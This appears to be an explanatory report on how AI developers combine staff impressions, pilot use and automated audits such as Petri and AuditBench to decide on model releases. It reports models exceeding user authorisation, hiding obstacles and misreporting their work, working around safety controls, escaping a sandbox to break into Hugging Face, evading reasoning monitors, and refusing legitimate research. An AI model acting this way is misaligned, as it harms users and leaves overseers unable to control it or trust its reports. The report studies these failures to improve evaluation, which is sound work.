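In an automated audit, an AI system simulates much of what the model encounters, such as a user's replies and the results of commands. Anthropic found that the system struggled to fake very long sessions convincingly. Bing Chat's testers could have kept talking to it for two hours, but simulating a day of programming requires many consistent details.

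Many of the worst behaviours were also rare. Anthropic's monitoring software found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. Even at a rate of one in a million, a random sample would need about three million transcripts to have a 95% chance of containing one.

The model's suspicion that it was being tested adds some further doubt. Researchers inferred from its internal activity that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. Anthropic thinks this is low enough for the tests to remain informative, especially alongside its other evidence.

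The small testing group was a more basic difficulty. Anthropic limited access because the model might be dangerous, but a few people can't try as wide a variety of tasks as a whole company will. Adding testers makes the check more realistic but exposes more systems to a model that nobody has cleared.

Replaying a week of old requests was an easy way to add variety, but staff had written those requests for earlier models. Once they had Mythos Preview, they used it more broadly and often supervised it less. Early testers said that for the first time they could leave a model to work alone on a task for many hours. The older requests would contain few good examples of this kind of use because they were written before it was possible.

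The 24-hour limit encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures. If a task takes eight hours, a tester can run it only three times in a day, one after another, and has little time to investigate an odd result. Anthropic also concluded that it should have rehearsed its tests on an earlier version to fix technical problems before the review began. A week-long review would ease these problems, but the testers still wouldn't be doing the work that the rest of the company does.

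Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools its staff use. It also based some of its audit scenarios on real sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had behaved badly. The company acknowledges that these scenarios could make a new model look safer than it is if the model behaves just as badly in different situations.

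In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue that tests before deployment are necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. They would rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents well and repeatedly reconsidering whether to authorise them.

The Mythos Preview case supports them up to a point, since monitored use revealed what the review had missed. However, monitoring usually detects a fault after the model has done something wrong. That is acceptable when the damage is small or reversible, but some of the incidents at Anthropic were neither trivial nor entirely confined to the company. A brief gate is still useful for catching a model that would do serious damage on its first day.

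### What staff reported from everyday use

Anthropic also collected "casual reports" from staff who used the model in their work. The clearest complaint about the final version was that it kept trying to finish tasks after hitting obstacles that should have made it stop and wait for a person. Anthropic sees this as a more common, less destructive form of the reckless behaviour in the serious incidents.

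So staff could recognise the general problem from their own work. The monitoring software was better suited to finding the rarest cases, because it could search far more sessions than any employee would read. In the monitored traffic, fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses contained attempts to get around restrictions, and fewer than one in 500,000 contained clearly dishonest behaviour.

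Staff had other complaints about earlier versions. The model often wrote technical prose so full of jargon that even experts struggled with it. It sometimes refused legitimate research tasks, responded to requests that nobody had made, or spent too much effort documenting its progress as it neared the limit of the text it could handle at once. According to Anthropic, most of these problems had largely improved by the final version.

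A few outside partners also tried the model and reported no serious incidents. This is weak reassurance, because a small trial can easily miss faults this rare.

### The "Impressions" section

The card for Mythos Preview was also Anthropic's first to include a section called "Impressions", with observations and favourite outputs from staff in a variety of jobs. Anthropic's reason was that every model has its own character, whose subtler aspects are hard to capture in formal evaluations.

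Staff found Mythos Preview less deferential than earlier models. It volunteered alternative ideas and was less likely to back down when someone disagreed, and users often called it the least sycophantic model they had worked with. At times this became overconfidence. A model this firm would score well on a test that counts how often it abandons its answer under pressure, even if the answers it kept were wrong.

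They also noticed that the model wrote densely, as if readers already knew what it knew. Some enjoyed this and compared the model to a highly competent colleague, while others found its statements hard to understand. The card is slightly inconsistent about whether this style persisted. In its account of casual reports, Anthropic lists dense writing among the faults that had largely improved, but in "Impressions" it describes it as the model's default.

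The model also tried to end conversations earlier than users expected, even on subjects that seemed to engage it. Anthropic found a related pattern when it had pairs of copies of the model talk to each other for 30 turns with no particular task. In 55% of the 200 conversations, the two copies ended up discussing their inability to finish. This only loosely supports what users noticed, because such artificial conversations tend to degenerate with other models too. With Opus 4.6, 57% ended in exchanges of single emoji.

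Opinions depended heavily on how people used the model. Programmers who gave it a long task and left it to work were impressed, while some who worked with it step by step found it too slow to help much. Some staff also thought it was "disrespectful" towards the AI agents it delegated tasks to. It could be curt with them, and it explained trivial points at length while leaving out things they needed to know.

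Anthropic says readers should treat these observations as illustrative, not as evidence for or against its formal evaluations. It warns that each one reflects a particular person and context and might not hold elsewhere. OpenAI, by contrast, had promised in May 2025 that qualitative signals could block a launch.

The caution is reasonable for a single anecdote but harder to defend when many colleagues independently make the same complaint. Anthropic added the section because formal tests miss some of a model's character, and people's impressions may be the only evidence of what the tests miss.

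The way Anthropic compiled part of the section is a better reason for caution. It gave Mythos Preview access to Slack discussions about itself and asked it to describe its own patterns of behaviour, so those passages contain staff impressions as summarised by the model. Separate runs gave consistent answers, but they came from the same model reading about the same subject, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. Anthropic also warns that the model tends to tell "overly crisp stories" that overlook nuance.

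### What changed with later models

Anthropic kept a section for reports from pilot use in its next cards, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). (Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for general use.) Neither card has a section on a 24-hour review or an "Impressions" section.

Anthropic may have repeated the review without giving it a section. Opus 4.8 was less capable than Mythos Preview, which made a special check less urgent. The omission is more notable for Mythos 5, which Anthropic called its most capable model yet, because the company had promised to repeat the review and explained in some detail how it would improve the process.

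Staff reported that Mythos 5 stopped complex tasks early for unclear reasons, wrote dense prose and occasionally hallucinated a user's approval for a risky action. Anthropic observed that none of these problems was entirely new. Comparing each model with the last helps reveal sudden changes, but it can let an old fault persist from release to release. Staff had also complained about dense writing in Mythos Preview two months earlier.

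Anthropic also said some of the feedback did not match the trends it found when it tried to measure the same behaviour more precisely. It didn't say which complaints these were, or whether it thought the staff had raised false alarms or noticed something the measurements missed. It concluded only that nothing in the reports meaningfully contradicted the picture from its formal evaluations.

Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic gave staff experience much more weight. Mythos 5 was more likely than many recent models to suspect it was in a test, which made its good results harder to trust. One of Anthropic's main reasons for trusting them anyway was that staff had not seen frequent or novel concerning behaviour during pilot use inside the company.

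Staff experience mattered even more when Anthropic decided whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, one of the capability levels in its safety policy. Anthropic said the most significant finding was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. Researchers are well placed to judge whether a model can do their job, probably more so than whether its tone will suit millions of users. Still, a judgement from everyday use helped settle a formal question about risk.

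Both later cards also include a new check, in which Claude reviews Anthropic's alignment assessment. For Mythos 5, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many internal Slack channels and asked it whether the draft assessment misrepresented or left out any important concern. Mythos Preview judged the draft fair and reported that it included every substantive concern it had found. In principle, such a review could show how closely testers' Slack messages match a company's account, which outsiders still don't know about the GPT-4o update.

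It is a modest safeguard, however. The reviewer, Claude, was Anthropic's own product, and it mistakenly wrote as if it were the model under assessment. Anthropic thought the review was slightly too positive, given the concerns Claude listed alongside it. The exercise also checks only whether a company reports its staff's concerns honestly, not whether it acts on them.

Monitoring of internal use continued to find problems. In its card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety controls, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised.

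Outside users also kept noticing changes in the models' character. Zvi, a blogger who reviews each new Claude model, found Claude Opus 5.5 far too deferential, almost the reverse of what staff had said about Mythos Preview. The model corrected him usefully when asked but consistently backed down when he objected. Because it did this without obvious flattery, he expects Anthropic's sycophancy measure to miss it.

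This is one person's experience, though Zvi points to related findings in Anthropic's card for the model, such as its tendency to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. Anthropic could check his complaint with a test like Naveed and Fain's, in which the researchers argued repeatedly for a wrong answer.

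## GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, GPT-6.2 Astra released

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded what users had authorised and misreported its own work. On 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, although Altman admitted at the launch that the new models were not yet pleasant enough to work with, and OpenAI's own tests had found GPT-6.2 Astra less honest than an earlier model about problems in its work. The two decisions suggest that misconduct can stop a release but doesn't always, and that an unpleasant manner doesn't stop one.

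### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

The Astra models are OpenAI's most powerful and can work as agents on long tasks with little supervision. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. OpenAI planned to add its successor to ChatGPT and Codex as soon as October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal broke the story. According to its report, as summarised in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's safety team found cases in which the model continued without asking permission, relied on external tools when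 this was unsafe, or failed to disclose accurately what it had and hadn't done.

The model was less prone to what Jain called "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Jain said a developer has to balance avoiding laziness against staying within scope, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

The severity of the trade-off depends on the model's judgement. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in each of 100 tasks. In 80, there is a permitted way round, such as repairing a broken script. In the other 20, the only way round is one the user hasn't authorised, such as borrowing a colleague's password. An agent that always gives up never oversteps, but it abandons 80 tasks it could have finished. One that always pushes on finishes those 80 but oversteps in the other 20. An agent that correctly judges nine in ten of each kind finishes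 72 and oversteps in only two. Rewarding persistence alone makes a model push on more often without improving its judgement.

OpenAI had recently seen its models overstep their limits during testing and training. Over the summer, two models it was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, a research model in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, Mint reports. OpenAI said the research model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

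Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that withholding the model had drawbacks for OpenAI, because its annual developer conference was the next day and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. He expected some people to call the decision a publicity stunt, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. He credits OpenAI for the decision but objects to a private company making it, because competitors may choose differently and OpenAI may not always behave sensibly.

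OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but sold a cheaper 6.1 model, GPT-6.1 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* uses it as a point of comparison.

### What evidence decided the matter

Scored tests probably played the largest part in the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson writes that, according to Jain, the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. The cases in the Journal's report could have come from those tests, from people reading transcripts, or from staff using the model at work. No press account gives a score, states the minimum OpenAI required, or mentions complaints from staff. In November, OpenAI said only that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

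OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company's release decisions combine test scores with observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing. The public record doesn't show how OpenAI combined this evidence for GPT-6.1 Astra, or how widely staff had used the model.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI had paused internal access to a model because of problems found in use. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model was trained for long tasks, and the limited number of staff using it encountered failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests from those failures, and made other changes, before restoring limited access.

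After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI similarly built a test of whether a model given an impossible task oversteps instead of stopping to ask for help. So even if OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test scores alone, some of the tests probably existed because people had watched earlier models misbehave.

Formal tests of the same fault can also give conflicting results. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But on the day of the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. In these attacks, the model tried to insert malicious code into software that other people rely on.

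The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Jackson reports that Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the result concerning because the model also attacked targets it had described as real. Based on the institute's test, the model OpenAI was already selling may also have had a serious problem with scope.

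### What the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra found

GPT-6.2 Astra was a clear improvement on many measures of ability. OpenAI reported that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It also scored 9 points higher on a test of scientific work.

The results were mixed on the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released. According to OpenAI's overview of its safety findings, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially tests of agentic work, but were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

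OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this fault in a section called "Blocker Deception". A blocker is an obstacle that prevents a model from completing its task. An agent would be deceptive about a blocker if, for example, it found that half of a program's checks wouldn't run and told the user only that the program passed.

GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore roughly level with GPT-6 Astra on most tests of conduct and worse at reporting obstacles. Because OpenAI's overview compares it with GPT-6 Astra, outsiders can't tell how much better it was than the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The two may be closely related, since OpenAI had said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra.

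One outside result on whether the model stays within scope was encouraging. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark. The previous best was 9.3%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Zvi, who quotes the result, doubts that such benchmarks measure alignment well.

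OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Zvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

Some evidence from OpenAI complicates this argument. It found that models that often reason about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. A model's awareness of being tested makes its score less reliable, but the score may be too low as well as too high.

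### How users and reviewers received it

When he announced the models, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with" and would prioritise this in future releases. He evidently knew of the weakness before most users had tried them. The same day, OpenAI described the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as "intuitive to collaborate with" and said many of its employees used it by default.

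Zvi published a largely negative review ten days later. He found GPT-6.2 Astra very intelligent but very unwise, because it could solve extremely hard problems yet struggle to work out what the user wanted. He wrote that it often did more than the user asked, and that it seemed good at producing whatever an AI grader would score highly, which might not be what the user intended. He judged most of the feedback he had seen to be negative.

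Every, a company that reviews AI models by using them for its own work, was harsher about GPT-6.2 Astra than Zvi had ever seen it be about a leading model. Some of its 30-person team get models before the public does. No one on the team who tried GPT-6.2 Astra switched back to it. They called it "a real step back for writing" and said it stopped too soon when asked to build a complete piece of software.

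Stopping too soon resembles the laziness that Jain had described. Extra caution introduced after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra would explain this, but not Zvi's complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra did too much. Poor judgement could explain both, since a model might give up at obstacles it was allowed to work around and also add work that nobody had requested.

Other users liked the model, mainly for difficult technical work. One told Zvi that it had finished a mathematics project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. Another thought it had worse judgement than the leading Claude models but wrote much more clearly, the opposite of Every's verdict on its prose. Several avoided talking to it by having Claude give it tasks and pass back the results, and one of them said it worked fine "as long as I don't need to interface with it".

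Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT’s new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt* is also favourable. The reviewer asked for a website to organise a family of about five, with a calendar, meal planner and list of chores, and got one she said she would use. Her prompt was long and specific, and it told the model not to ask questions. Even critics thought the model did well on similar tasks, and the test gave her little chance to find out what the model was like to work with over several days.

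These impressions can't show what share of all users disliked the model. People who reply to a blogger are mostly enthusiasts, and many of them already preferred Claude. Some complaints may also have quickly become outdated. One user called the model "basically unusable at first" because it refused his requests, but said an update had fixed this.

### Which faults stopped a release

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI blocks a model for behavior it can measure, especially behavior that has already caused incidents, but tolerates a manner people dislike. Its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fits this explanation well.

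But measurement can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April even though Apollo Research found that it often falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra despite measuring a decline in how honestly the model reported obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra, which it withheld, also had a problem with honesty, but it overstepped its authority as well, which can harm people who never chose to use it.

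That difference may have been decisive. Alternatively, GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much less honest than the other two, or OpenAI may have been more cautious in September because of the recent incidents. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the scores.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat personality as a possible reason to block a launch. GPT-6.2 Astra is a better test of that promise than the goblin habit. The goblins were mostly harmless and some users enjoyed them, whereas the chief executive acknowledged a general weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's manner on the day it launched. OpenAI may have formally considered the problem and decided that it wasn't serious enough to block the launch. There is no public record of whether it did, whether any tester asked for a delay, or what Every's staff told OpenAI beforehand.

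There is a good case that OpenAI was right not to delay. People quickly notice when a model is tiresome, and they can switch to another. Those with hard problems may find the model worth the trouble, and withholding it would have denied them its help. A company also loses customers if its model is unpleasant, so it has a reason to fix the fault even without a gate. This argument doesn't apply to flattery, because flattery tends to attract users.

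It is harder to decide which complaints are only about manner. A model that misinterprets what its user wants is annoying in a conversation, but an agent with access to a company's systems could act on the same misinterpretation. OpenAI describes a real case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages and the agent disabled security alerts because it treated the instruction as covering them.

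Such errors matter more when the model does research. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, a measure of how much a model could help develop other AI systems. Its system card lists misleading accounts of experiments among the ways such a model could corrupt the research behind later safety decisions. A report that leaves out known obstacles is a mild example of a misleading account.

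A developer could investigate the overlap by checking what the model did in sessions that testers describe as frustrating. The testers may object only to its manner, such as curt or long-winded replies, but if it often did things the user hadn't asked for or hid that it was stuck, they would have found the same faults for which OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

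## Measuring a change of personality

When a tester complains that a model feels off, the developer needs to find out whether the model has changed, and how. If the complaint is about a particular word, as it was with the goblins, the developer can count how often the model uses it. But most complaints are about something harder to count, such as flattery or bossiness.

Researchers have developed several methods that could confirm such an impression, or perhaps make the tester unnecessary. These include comparing two models' answers, imitating a particular kind of user, having one AI system question another, and examining the numbers inside the model. Each method still depends on a person to supply something, such as a set of prompts or the name of a trait, which limits what it can find.

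### Comparing paired answers

An experienced tester often puts the same questions to two models and reads the answers side by side. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) automates this. From a set of prompts that both models have answered, a language model reads 20 pairs of answers and proposes qualities on which the two models differ, each expressed as a scale, such as formal to friendly.

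Two other language models then act as judges on a larger set of pairs. They score each pair 1 if model A's answer is higher on the scale than model B's, −1 if it is lower and 0 if the two are about the same. Each judge scores every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and if its score depends on the order, the program counts the pair as a tie.

The program discards a quality if the judges don't agree about it well enough. It measures their agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for the fact that two judges will sometimes agree by luck:

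κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of pairs on which the judges agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge gives each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two judges each find the new model more flattering in 70% of pairs and the old one in 30%. By chance, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of the pairs. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. VibeCheck discards qualities with a kappa below 0.2, which is a lenient standard, since judges in this example would pass if they agreed on 67% of pairs.

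A quality must also distinguish the two models. The program averages its scores over all the pairs and discards the quality if the average is below 0.05. If the new model is more flattering in 30 pairs out of 100, less flattering in 20 and about the same in the rest, the average is 0.10 and the program keeps the quality.

Dunlap and colleagues also want a quality to predict which answers people prefer, but the program doesn't discard qualities that fail to. It prompts the proposing model for qualities that would be informative to users. The researchers assume that these qualities matter and measure afterwards how well they predict preference.

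The researchers tried the program on votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) in which people had compared Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. Using ten qualities, the program correctly identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time and correctly predicted the voter's preference 61% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time for both. Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics.

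A fixed list of ten common qualities predicted preference just as well (61%) but identified the model only 72% of the time. Discovering new qualities therefore helped describe how the models differed but did little to explain what voters liked.

The link to preference could still have been very useful to OpenAI in April 2025, when it knew that users preferred HH but apparently not why. If a program had reported that HH praised users more and that answers with more praise won more votes, the good A/B result would have looked like a warning. The same figure could mislead a developer who assumes that any quality people prefer is a good one. A quality can also predict votes without causing them. Dunlap and colleagues give the example of a model that is engaging, but that people prefer for its accuracy.

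The program's main weakness is that it can measure only the differences the proposing model detects. In one test, the researchers compared its findings with ten differences that 200 human annotators had found between ChatGPT's answers and answers written by people. It found most of them, but missed that ChatGPT may invent facts and sticks to the literal question. The researchers suspect that the proposing model, itself a GPT model, was bad at detecting the weaknesses of GPT models. A model that flatters people might similarly fail to detect flattery.

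The small number of pairs is another limit. If a fault appears in 2% of answers, 20 pairs have only a one-in-three chance of including it. The proposed qualities can also vary between runs, so two teams checking the same update might get different lists.

### Finding a change nobody had described

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used a similar method on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They collected both versions' answers to 1,000 prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. The program reported that the stable version was more conversational and told more of a story, while a newer preview used more structure, such as headings and tables. Nobody had documented these differences. The researchers then counted the tables themselves and found them in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's.

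A developer could easily have run this check before a release, and it found a real change of manner without anyone specifying the change in advance. However, a change in formatting is easy to see in the text. In another test by the same researchers, the method completely missed the assumption of a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Few of the prompts gave the model a reason to reveal this assumption, and later analysis found that it never stated it in its answers. Human testers also miss faults when none of them raises the relevant subject.

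Kempf and colleagues score each reported difference on *frequency*, how often it appears at all, and *accuracy*, how often it points to the right model when it does appear. In another test, they compared an ordinary model with a version whose training on risky financial advice had made it generally harmful. Harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of comparisons, but it came from the altered model every time. A developer who looked only at frequency might have dismissed it as noise.

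Anyone who compares enough answers from two versions of a model will find some differences that are due to chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a program that guards against this by dividing the prompts into two groups. It uses the answers to one group to propose a difference and the answers to the other to test it. A company could check a tester's impression in the same way. It would use the conversations that made the tester uneasy to decide what to look for, then look for it in new answers from both versions.

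### Imitating a particular user

VibeCheck treats everyone who uses a model as one population. Itzhak and colleagues tried to automate the judgement of a particular person.

The research began with a survey of how people, mostly technical users, test models in practice. The most common methods were trying a task from their own work and comparing two models' answers side by side. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% mentioned correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well an answer fitted their way of working.

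The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. They used language models to help pick out the individual tests and sort them by what people had asked and what they had looked for in the answers. People varied a task's difficulty, how much background they gave and how much they left vague. They looked at aspects of the answers such as tone, mental effort and whether the model seemed trustworthy.

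In the automated version, a language model first turns a short description, such as "I'm a novice Python student", into a profile of what that person would ask for and value. It then rewrites standard coding problems as the person might have put them. Finally, other language models compare two models' answers from the person's point of view, on about seven separate qualities. If only one model's code passes the problem's tests, that model wins. Otherwise, the program combines the verdicts, giving more weight to the qualities the person cares about.

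The most striking result is for beginners, where personalised problems raised GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-4o from 0.09 to 0.94. A possible reason comes from the researchers' reading of answers in another contest, between GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5.1 tended to give a concise solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote at length, like a tutor. Nothing in the original problems indicates that a beginner is asking, so a terse answer looks bad to a judge who imagines a beginner reading it, but GPT-5.1 could adapt once the prompt made the reader clear.

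If that is right, the swing partly measures how well a model responds when people tell it what they need. That is useful to know, but many users never tell a model they are beginners, and the original result may be more realistic for them.

The effect also depended on the models. Gemini 3 Pro's win rate against the much smaller Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.48 to 0.93 for beginners, but a larger Qwen3 model's win rate against a smaller one stayed at 0.54 for beginners.

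All the judges in these contests were language models, and GPT-5.1 both rewrote the problems and judged its own answers. It may have favoured itself, but that can't explain much of the swing, because it was also on the panel when it won only 9% of the comparisons on the original problems. The trends were also mostly similar when a Qwen model rewrote the problems.

The limited human checking is a bigger weakness. Six graduate students judged a sample of 32 comparisons, and on the original problems they agreed with the machine judges 89% of the time. Agreement was probably easier because the researchers had chosen comparisons on which at least two machine judges agreed. Only eight of the comparisons used personalised problems, on which the 0.94 figure is based, and the results for those were inconclusive.

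Developers could use this method to preserve what a good tester does. A tester who worries about users in distress could write a profile of one, and the company could use it to test every later version, even after the tester had left. But Itzhak and colleagues tested the method only on coding problems that a model answers once, where a program can check at least whether the code works. A program can't check personal advice that way, so the judges would have to decide everything by taste.

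### Having one model question another

An automated behavioural audit goes further by holding whole conversations with the model. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that does this with three models. The *auditor* plays the user, the *target* is the model under test, and the *judge* scores the conversation afterwards.

A researcher starts by writing a "seed instruction", a short description of a scenario. In one of Anthropic's examples, the auditor plays a hospital patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them through a drip. The auditor writes the patient's messages and responds to the target's answers. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. When the target has tools, such as file access, the auditor invents their results.

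The judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 on each of 36 qualities, and the researcher can change the list. Most of the qualities concern misconduct, such as deceiving the user, but one is whether the model is funny. Another covers anything that "needs attention", so the judge can flag a fault that isn't on the list.

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much less likely to encourage a user's delusions, which Anthropic regards as an extreme form of sycophancy. Anthropic was testing its own model with its own tool, though GPT-5 roughly tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5 overall. A test like this would have been directly relevant to HH, which congratulated a user who had stopped taking medication.

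Petri's scores mean little on their own because they depend on the scenarios. A score of 3 for sycophancy could mean that the model is fairly candid, or that most of the scenarios gave it no reason to flatter anyone. Anthropic considers the scores more useful for comparing models, which is what a developer needs to do to find out whether an update has changed a model's personality.

Anthropic says one experiment took more than an afternoon to build from scratch and about 15 minutes to recreate with Petri. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people outside the company will see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* includes more than 170 seed instructions.

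### Weaknesses of automated audits

The seed instructions limit what Petri can find. Anthropic says current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios, so people still have to supply the ideas. An audit can run hundreds of conversations overnight and still miss a fault that none of the scenarios triggers.

The auditor's writing can also reveal that the conversation is a test. Its messages contained the word "curious" 233 times as often as real chat messages did, and almost six times as many questions. A later version of Petri has an add-on called Dish, which makes tests more realistic by using the instructions and software that surround the model in real use. Very long sessions remain hard to fake, as Anthropic found in its review of Mythos Preview.

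The judges are not entirely consistent either. When Anthropic had the same judge score the same conversations twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 also rated OpenAI's models as better behaved than other judges did.

A more troubling result is that scores can depend on the background material given to the auditor. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) varied this material while using Petri to test coding agents for faults including reward hacking, in which an agent uses an unintended workaround to get through an impossible task. With one pair of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read how the target had behaved on a related benchmark. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the benchmark's paper, with none of the target's answers, produced most of the same increase. With another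 pair, the score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor received a real codebase instead.

The target model was the same in each of these comparisons. A company that improved its auditor's instructions between two releases could therefore see a large change in the score even if the model had not changed. To avoid this, the company would have to audit both the old and new versions with the same auditor, instructions and judge.

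Slater and colleagues also measured sycophancy, which they defined as supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user. The background material had no consistent effect on it. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the codebase raised one target's scores and lowered the other's. Each combination had only 20 conversations, so some of this variation could be due to chance.

### How often automated investigators find a planted fault

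In an ordinary audit, nobody knows for certain what is wrong with the model, or therefore how much the audit missed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *AuditBench* by planting the faults themselves. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it had learned not to admit. An AI agent then investigated each version and made ten guesses about the behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right.

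The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which made the model continue many varied pieces of plain text outside the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Adding summaries of Petri audits to chat alone lowered the rate slightly, to 30.9%. The agent tended to follow up on what the summaries mentioned instead of exploring on its own, and Petri's standard scenarios were mostly about high-stakes sabotage.

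Several of the planted behaviours were changes of personality, and the results for these varied widely. One model flattered every user, and the agent found this reliably just by chatting. Another deferred to users even when they were wrong. The agent identified this in 17 of 64 attempts by chatting and in 41 with Petri's summaries. Deference often appears only after the user has pushed back, so it makes sense that longer conversations brought it out better.

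A third model became much peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm accurately, but the agent wrongly concluded that the model was sycophantic. OpenAI's testers may have made the opposite mistake with HH, by describing sycophancy as a change of tone.

These percentages may not carry over to a real release. The researchers planted each fault through narrow training, which may make it easier to find than one that emerges gradually from many adjustments. But a commercial model usually hasn't learned to hide its faults, and the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was far from the most capable model available by late 2026.

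Automated investigators also raise false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an auditor read a model's answers and either described its hidden quirk or concluded that it had none. One model was an ordinary Llama with no planted quirk. After reading 50 answers, the auditor cleared this model in 49% of trials under one prompt and 53% under another. Under a third prompt, which forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor cleared it only 8% of the time and usually reported a made-up goal of maximising user engagement.

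The 8% is partly due to a prompt that pushed the model into a false confession. But even in the better results, the auditor wrongly flagged a sound model about half the time. A company that let such an auditor block releases would hold up many sound models. The auditor would be more useful for raising suspicions that people then check.

### Looking inside the model

A developer can also examine a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes while it reads and writes. A *persona vector* is a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. Chen and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, formalised the method in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists monitoring a model's character as one use of persona vectors.

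To find the direction for flattery, the developer has the model answer a set of questions under an instruction to flatter the user, and again under an instruction not to. It records the activations at one layer of the model and averages them over each answer, then over each group of answers. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

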